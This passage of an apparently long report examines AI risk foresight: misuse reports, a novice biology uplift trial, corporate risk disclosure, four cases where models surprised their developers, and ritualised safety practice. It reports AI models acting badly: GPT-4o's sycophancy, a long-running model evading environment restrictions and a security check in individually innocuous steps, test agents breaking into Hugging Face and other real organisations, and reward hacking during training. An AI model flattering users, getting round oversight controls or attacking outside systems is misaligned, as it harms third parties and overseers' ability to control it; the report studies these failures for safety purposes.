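| Working out a model's parameters by questioning it | Competitors trained their own models on its answers | Seen in another form |
| Attacks with AI-controlled drones or robots | Weapons developers used AI to write and test software | Seen in another form |
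| Tricking a self-driving car into crashing | None of Anthropic's seven categories of misuse covers this | Not seen |
| A biological attack planned with AI | Scientists sought help with risky research, but Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm | Not seen |

The prediction about language was particularly accurate. In one romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking staff, while a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI thinks the group probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but much of its evidence comes from the scammers' own messages. Anthropic found that a China-aligned operator who knew no Arabic had used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria.

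Most of these crimes are old ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a romance-scam chatbot and a service supplying false identities. The ten cases in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* included deceptive job offers. In the October edition, OpenAI observed that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, and were increasingly using several models.

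Forecasters were right that AI would make propaganda cheap to produce, but finding an audience is still hard. OpenAI saw some posts get tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. Anthropic banned a company running about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters and found no evidence that its content had spread into real communities. Russian state media, which already had an audience, published and broadcast material that Claude had helped to write. A threat model of propaganda should therefore cover who can distribute the text as well as who can produce it.

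The most detailed figures on misuse are about hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malicious tools or similar capabilities, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

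Better detection may explain part of that rise, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Their risk score also measures how worrying the activity looks, not how much damage it did. Still, they found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (correlation 0.28). That is a problem for threat models like the one for GPT-2, which sorted attackers by skill and resources. If an AI model can supply the skill, someone in the lowest tier may be able to do what the threat model attributes only to the highest.

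The 2018 report's timing may have been too early. Its five-year window ended in February 2023, but Anthropic did not publish its first account of a largely autonomous hacking campaign until November 2025. People forecasting AI test scores have usually made the opposite mistake, expecting slower progress than occurred. The comparison is loose, because the report described such attacks as plausible rather than likely, and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

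Biology is the hardest area to judge, because the same research can help people make a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The researchers were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, whereas many threat models focus on novices. In one case, safeguards kept a researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, leaving only the weakest ones, which gave limited and mostly clerical help. In another, a company reselling access to Claude built a system that sent refused requests to a more permissive competitor.

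These reports can't show how common each misuse is. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and each company can detect misuse of only its own services. "Seen" in the table therefore means someone misused AI in that way, while "not seen" is much weaker evidence that nobody did.

### The trial with 153 novices

The fear that AI could turn a beginner into a capable virologist is easier to test than most forecasts of misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial whose results forecasters had overestimated. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and they all worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions.

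Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often suggested the wrong materials or genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

The result is good evidence against the strongest fears about models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. The models' safety filters were off, so they didn't cause the low success rate.

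But AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and more of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

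The question also remains open for later models. The trial ended in August 2025, and newer systems make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. People are also getting more practice with AI, and 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects. The trial tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about the trained scientists in Anthropic's cases.

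*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit for biology tasks done on a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test requiring long answers about virology, where the AI group scored 0.53 and the others 0.58. AI seems to have helped novices more with short questions and coding than with long pieces of work. That gap could narrow as models improve, so a developer would need to repeat the laboratory trial with newer ones.

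### Deployers know the users but not the model

Many people use AI through a deployer's product and never deal with the developer. A bank that offers its customers an AI assistant knows which frauds they fall for, but it may not know how easily a criminal could manipulate the model. The developer knows more about the model but much less about the bank's customers, so the two would have to share what they know to write a good threat model.

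Sometimes only the deployer can see misuse. The company reselling Claude to virologists sent their requests through a service that kept no data, so Anthropic could not see what they contained. This company was helping its users evade the safeguards, but an honest deployer with the same arrangement would have to watch for misuse itself.

People who build software often don't look for harms in advance. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers about the unintended consequences of their work. The researchers generally thought it important to consider these consequences but rarely did. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and academic pressure to make fast progress and publish. Deployers may face similar pressure to launch products, but these interviews can't show how common the problem is in companies.

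One remedy is to remind people of possible harms while they work. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that appears beside the instructions someone is writing for an AI application. For an English-to-French translator, for example, it shows a warning symbol, related news articles, and a list of possible uses and harms written by a language model. The user can then explore who might be affected and edit the list. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants became better at identifying possible harms on their own after using the tool.

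That result is promising, but the study did not follow finished products to see which harms occurred. News articles also direct attention to what has already gone wrong, and a language model's output may omit the same new dangers that its users overlook.

The largest companies say little in public about the AI risks they face. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from 200 companies, including the world's 100 largest by market value, to see whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. The 96 deployers among the 100 largest mentioned an average of three risks each. Only 34% of these deployers mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, 28% fraud and scams, and 13% disinformation.

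Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it, which suggests that deployers use some of what they know about their own business. Among the 100 largest companies, 14% of those in industries that experts rated moderately vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud mentioned it. In extremely vulnerable industries, the share was higher but still only 49%.

These figures measure disclosure rather than preparation, because a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues also looked for protective measures and found at least one at 71 of the 100 largest companies. The companies rarely explained which risk a measure addressed, so a customer who reads that a bank has "AI safeguards" usually can't tell whether those safeguards would stop a scammer.

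## Four cases in which a model surprised its developer

Models surprised OpenAI or Anthropic in four well-documented cases between April 2025 and July 2026, although developers should find it easier to foresee their own models' behaviour than misuse. Developers train the models, test them and decide who can use them, but misuse depends partly on strangers, so they are bound to miss some of it. The last case led Anthropic to find similar incidents in its own tests. The companies published their own accounts afterwards, and documents from before the events show some of what they had expected.

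### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when that was bad for them. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

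OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before launch, the update's results in OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who were given it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it, and some thought it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against the good numbers and decided to launch the update.

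OpenAI says its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But no test in the launch process measured it. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. So OpenAI had identified the risk but had not predicted when it would appear or prepared a safeguard, and the testers' unease did not change the decision to launch.

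People often recommend cautious trials like the A/B test as an alternative to prediction. This one failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that users liked. Testing the update on ten times as many people would only have made the good result look more certain. OpenAI needed a test of sycophancy. It could, for example, have asked the model a factual question with and without a hint that the user believed the wrong answer, and counted how often the hint changed the reply. OpenAI could have run such a test without foreseeing how the changes would combine.

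OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The documents from before the event are most useful in the hacking case. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, reported the company's results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would now plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber risk in its framework. A High model can build working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

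This was a planning assumption rather than a forecast, because OpenAI gave no probability and a weaker model would not have proved it wrong. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that the company had issued a similar warning about biological weapons. Such an assumption lets staff start building safeguards without waiting for a test result.

Anthropic had been testing its models for hacking ability since February 2025. On 24 February 2026, it removed cyber operations from its safety policy. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, as GovAI points out in a footnote, and Anthropic had listed it only as a capability under "active assessment". Still, the timing was poor. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout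 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month as the policy change.

Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks.

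Even so, the capability was partly predictable, and therefore not fully emergent. Security flaws are usually programming mistakes, so a model that gets much better at programming should also get better at finding them. Earlier models were already improving at this, so the surprise was the size of the jump.

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested the model's cyber capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Harder academic tests followed within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on two of them.

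| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Successful attacks on ExploitGym (898 known flaws in widely used software) | 15 | 157 |
| Full control of the target program on ExploitBench (41 flaws in a browser component) | 0 | 21 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the 20-step task discussed earlier. The average number of steps rose by just over a third, but the number of completed attacks rose from none to three. Anyone who extended the trend in completed attacks would have predicted zero.

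The institute's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site. The academic tests did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of this skill was hard enough at the time, so Anthropic had to judge the model by having it look for new flaws in real software.

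Anthropic had recognised hacking as a danger but had not said when it would become serious, and its safeguards were not ready. It planned to test new filters on a less capable model first, so it kept Mythos Preview from general release. It gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Testing the finished model changed a major decision, but an earlier forecast might have led Anthropic to have the filters ready in time.

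Some people think Anthropic overreacted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Anthropic's caution may still have been warranted, because OpenAI's own safeguards or the repairs already under way may have helped prevent one. But GPT-5.5's launch suggests that one company's restraint only briefly delays the release of models this capable. Cheng and colleagues, writing in May, expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

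### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal chat channel, but the rules of the public competition it was working on required posting them on a public website. The model followed the competition's rules, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, and published the results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check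 stopped it, it worked around the check in steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

OpenAI's tests before this internal use had caught none of the misbehaviour. The tests suited models that work for shorter periods, and many of the company's safety controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

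That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the situations it recreated, and the model does not always repeat its behaviour when OpenAI replays them. A good result is therefore weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI had long listed loss of control as a severe risk, but that category is too broad to count as a warning about this specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, had come closer. It said that Mythos Preview would occasionally ignore instructions and common-sense norms to get past a technical obstacle. OpenAI's best preparation was to limit and monitor the model's use, which did not depend on predicting what would go wrong.

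Even this careful trial had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other competitors had already seen the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. In this case, the leaked method was a harmless trick for training small models.

### The Hugging Face incident and similar ones at Anthropic

The day after OpenAI published that account, it disclosed a much more serious failure. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models, many of them running at once as agents, were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and broke in to get them.

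OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been warnings for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving each other messages through a shared software service, and some reached the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing the same service. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. |
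| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline and added protections. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

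OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to respond between the first sighting and the break-in, and two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. It admits that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts did not lead to an incident. But by 5 July staff had found that agents in a test had taken over one of the company's own systems, and the tests restarted two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the agents' messages to each other or understand their significance.

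OpenAI's planning assumption from December had been right about the ability. But OpenAI had described its safeguards mainly as protection against outsiders: training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting abuse and vetting the people who get the strongest tools. It gave some attention to its own systems, mentioning hardened infrastructure and controls on outgoing traffic. It also said that High models might break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, which, taken literally, meant that a model might break out of its own test environment in the same way, as the agents did in July.

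OpenAI had also misjudged where monitoring mattered most. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated on staff use of its strongest models and on those models' main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools. When OpenAI later applied the review system it already used in its products to some of the agents' activity, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

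OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The two organisations it was able to contact had not noticed the access either.

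These models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and was in a simulation. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued in all four of its runs. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.
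- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it had already broken in.

Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat reassuring but accepts that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

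Anthropic had described part of this risk in its April risk update, where it said that its test environments "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that could let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. But it analysed only paths to harm from the use of models inside Anthropic, so the analysis did not cover a break-in at an unrelated company during an outside firm's test.

Anthropic had also acted on a related warning. In April, worried about attacks on its systems and about its own growing use of AI agents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran would have helped. These are ordinary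 precautions, and a pre-mortem with the people who set up the tests could easily have produced both.

Other organisations missed the same risk. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reproduces a report that a model under development at Meta hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a similar mistake. The AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, although in that case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

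### What kind of surprise each case was

Developers mostly forecast what their models will be able to do, using scaling laws, capability indices and thresholds. But of the four cases, only Mythos Preview was mainly a surprise about ability.

| Case | What was surprising | Could a forecast have helped? | Did a cautious trial help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The combined effect of changes that looked harmless | Not much, but a test for the known risk probably would have | No, because users in the trial liked the model |
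| Mythos Preview | The size of the jump | Yes, with the direction but probably not the size | Yes, testing came before general release |
| Long-running model | Its persistence in getting past restrictions | Only in general terms | Yes, at little cost |
| Hugging Face, with Anthropic's similar incidents | Attacks on real companies during tests | Yes, if OpenAI had applied its forecast to its test environment and Anthropic had checked for the misconfigurations it knew were possible | No, the harm happened during the tests |

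In every case, somebody had named at least the general risk beforehand, but nobody had publicly given it a date or a probability. A longer list of risks would have made little difference. OpenAI needed to turn its concern about sycophancy into a launch test, and both companies needed to use what they knew about hacking when choosing where to test for it. These failures were in prospecting and probing, the later steps of foresight, rather than in perceiving.

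### Limited release as an alternative to prediction

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should first give a model to a few people and watch it closely. When something goes wrong, the developer should pause, turn the failure into a test, improve the safeguards and only then widen access. Someone who accepts this might think that money would do more good spent on monitoring and quick ways to withdraw a model than on forecasting.

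The argument is strong for failures that appear quickly and that the developer can reverse. Nobody had to predict that the long-running model would follow the wrong set of instructions, because OpenAI saw it happen and could respond. Real use also produces situations that a test designer would never think of, and OpenAI learned things from a few weeks of monitored use that its existing tests had missed.

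But a small trial can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate after a trial without any failures:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in the next million tasks. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 runs would miss the problem about 65% of the time. The real odds depend on which tests the trial includes, because four of the six bad runs came from one badly set-up exercise.

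The more serious objection is that some first failures cost too much. Expected harm can be written as

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

A limited release directly reduces only the first number. That works well for sycophancy, where each conversation does a little harm and the total is large mainly because there are so many users. If OpenAI had given the bad update to 1% of them, it would have avoided roughly 99% of the harm. A limited release works much less well when a single failure can be a disaster, such as one user getting a workable plan for a biological weapon or one agent breaking into a hospital's network. No one can withdraw information or stolen data once it is out, as even the harmless leak from the long-running model showed.

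The Hugging Face incident is a real example of this objection. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability before releasing the models, as a cautious developer should. The test itself gave the models an opportunity to cause harm, and people outside the company suffered the consequences, although Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

Limited release also requires some prediction, because the developer has to decide beforehand how bad the first failure could be, how strong the containment needs to be, and what to monitor. The GPT-4o trial failed because OpenAI measured the wrong thing, and the hacking tests failed because OpenAI underestimated what the models could do to their environment. A rough forecast of the worst plausible ability would be enough to decide how strong the containment should be, and the trial could then reveal details that forecasts are unlikely to get right. For the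 most dangerous abilities, the containment should be in place before the first test, not just before release.

### Risks that developers caught early

These cases are a biased sample because each one came to light through a surprise. They can show how foresight fails but not how often. Developers also chose which incidents to publish, and Anthropic found its own only because it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that never searched would appear to have had no such incidents. Outsiders also usually see little evidence of the dangers a company prevents. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which it prepared before it had proof that it needed them, are one example of successful foresight.

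Anthropic staff also saw signs of reward hacking in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. Reward hacking means finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the task properly. For example, the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and used those again only after repairing them.

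To find out what it had avoided, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating and put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies, and it was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is better evidence that Anthropic prevented a danger than the absence of an accident would be. But the experiment concentrated on flawed tasks, so it probably exaggerates what would have happened in ordinary training. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents.

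OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, Astra, before any release, which is a more direct success for a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company concluded from test results from the previous few days and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports was its first pause over safety concerns.

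OpenAI had defined the danger in advance, tested for it and changed its plans, although its safeguards were not ready and it had given no date. But it reached this conclusion less than three weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The company says the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, but nobody can know whether it would have responded as firmly to the same test results a month earlier.

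## Which foresight practices become ritual

A foresight practice has become a ritual when it can no longer change an important decision, however many meetings and reports it produces. The tests of Astra were not a ritual in this sense, because OpenAI slowed its development in response to the results. Researchers have studied such rituals in schools, hospitals, oil companies and ordinary workplaces since the 1970s, and their work gives some idea of which routines at AI developers are most likely to become rituals.

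### Where the idea comes from

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations keep elaborate rules and departments that have little to do with their daily work because laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation that fits the definition gains trust and money, whether or not this makes it better at its job. But general rules often suit the actual work badly, so managers keep the official structure, leave staff to sort out the work informally and avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of structure from work decoupling. By their account, inspections become ceremonial, and hospitals try to ignore their cure rates.

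Decoupling is most likely where results are hard to judge. An AI developer can easily tell whether a model writes better code than the last one, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely. If Meyer and Rowan are right, its safety routines are more likely to decouple than its product tests.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied plans for disasters such as huge oil spills and nuclear attacks. He found that the plans had no chance of working but reassured people that someone was in control, and he called them fantasy documents. He describes one from Alaska in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press). The oil industry said it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons, and its figures accounted for 97.5% of the oil. Clarke says that recovering 20% of a spill on open water would be a success, and that nobody has ever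 done it. The planners had based their assumptions about an enormous spill on small ones in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work. Officials approved the plans without requiring realistic tests.

The accounting scholar Michael Power found something similar in auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that when auditors can't easily check an activity such as teaching, they instead check the organisation's system for controlling it. A university may then keep excellent records of its course reviews but have little idea whether students learn anything. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics of the book with a later theory of how the audit trail shapes an organisation.

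Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish everything an organisation does to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments (safety work), from the prevention of injury (the safety of work). Because prevention is extremely hard to measure, organisations rely instead on evidence that people did the safety work.

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave three reasons why organisations do safety work that may not change the job itself. They want to show outsiders that they are safe, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Field workers at another company told him they reported only the problems they couldn't hide, so the company kept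 producing incident reports that left out much of what managers needed to know. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't name an objective for their own tasks.

Rae and Provan think some of this is useful. An organisation that did no safety work could not convince anyone it was doing enough, and might not be able to operate at all. A ritual can therefore benefit a company even though it doesn't help the company anticipate risks.

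### Ritual, honest failure and deception

Whether a practice is a ritual depends on two numbers:

chance of changing a decision = chance of an unwelcome finding × chance that the company acts on it

If either number is zero, the practice is a ritual for that decision. This happens when a test is so vague that no result would count as bad news, or when a launch date is so firm that no result would move it. In the second case, greater accuracy wouldn't help. A low number doesn't by itself make a practice a ritual, just as a smoke alarm that rarely goes off is still useful because people leave the building when it does.

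Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability before release and reports nothing alarming, and criminals then use the model to break into a bank. If the test was too weak to reveal the danger, but the company would have delayed the release after a bad result, the test was an honest failure. If nobody had the power to delay the release, the test was a ritual, however good it was. If staff saw a bad result and reported a good one, that was deception.

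The GPT-4o update was an honest failure by this standard. OpenAI used its test results to decide on the launch, but it had no test for sycophancy.

People who take part in rituals are usually sincere. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence that ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Clarke says of the oil companies and governments that "they may well believe in it". A regulator who looks only for liars will therefore miss most rituals. But a manager who tells the public that a review can stop a launch, knowing that it can't, is deceiving them.

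A practice's history can help show whether it has become a ritual, but only slowly, so outsiders also need signs they can check sooner. If each of a company's reviews had a 10% chance of changing a decision, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 reviews in a row changed no decisions.

| Sign | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding would change the decision | Ask beforehand which result would cause a delay, and who would order it | The company can easily reverse the decision later |
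| Staff reuse the text | Put another model's name in the assessment and see if it still reads as true | The two models are nearly the same |
| Nobody scores past predictions | Ask for last year's predictions with the outcomes marked | The predictions were about very rare disasters |
| The review comes after the decision | Compare the two dates | The company wants to learn something for the next decision |

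A foresight practice is by definition a ritual if none of its findings would change any decision. Reused text, unscored predictions and late reviews are evidence that a practice has become a ritual, but they don't prove it. A company whose practice shows all three should have to explain what the practice is for.

### Three practices that drifted

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff put each danger in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the danger's priority. Official standards encouraged many organisations to adopt the method. When the risk analyst Tony Cox examined it in 2008, little rigorous research had tested whether it improved decisions. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of dangers.

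A risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose it has likelihood bands of under 10%, 10% to 50% and over 50%, and damage bands of under $1 million, $1 million to $10 million and over $10 million. A 45% chance of losing $9 million is medium on both scales. A 55% chance of losing $1.1 million is high on likelihood and medium on damage, so it gets a higher priority. But the expected loss is about $4 million for the first risk and $0.6 million for the second.

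Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when the more likely dangers are the less severe ones. AI developers face roughly this pattern, since a biological attack is far less likely than flattery, which can occur in millions of conversations, but would do much more harm.

A crude risk matrix is a bad tool, but it is not a ritual if a company uses it to decide which danger to deal with first. It becomes a ritual when staff choose a danger's cell to fit a decision they have already made, which is easy to do because two honest people can put the same danger in different cells.

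American intelligence agencies train analysts in structured techniques, which are set procedures for challenging assumptions and comparing explanations. A 2004 law made these techniques mandatory, according to later research, but in a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, one in three said they never used them.

In the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) describe a pilot study in which publications using the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes than other publications. Some of the publications using the techniques did not show readers the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique. Artner and colleagues also found that agencies were using the techniques more without systematically evaluating whether they worked.

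Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested one of the best-known techniques, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in a 2019 experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. An analyst using it lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them, which should make the analyst less likely to look only for supporting evidence. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. The experiment shows why a completed form is poor evidence that somebody did the thinking, though it doesn't show that the technique is a ritual in intelligence agencies.

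In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the possible consequences of their research for society. It told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, and that those submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. Reviewers could raise ethical problems separately, but the statement itself had almost no effect on whether a paper was accepted. Researchers who later read a sample of the statements found that some were more specific than others. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. Writing one may have led some authors to choose their next project more carefully, but this benefit would be very hard to detect.

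### Scoring the safety frameworks

In all three cases, an authority asked for a document or procedure and few people checked what it achieved. AI developers' safety frameworks are in a similar position now that governments have begun to require them.

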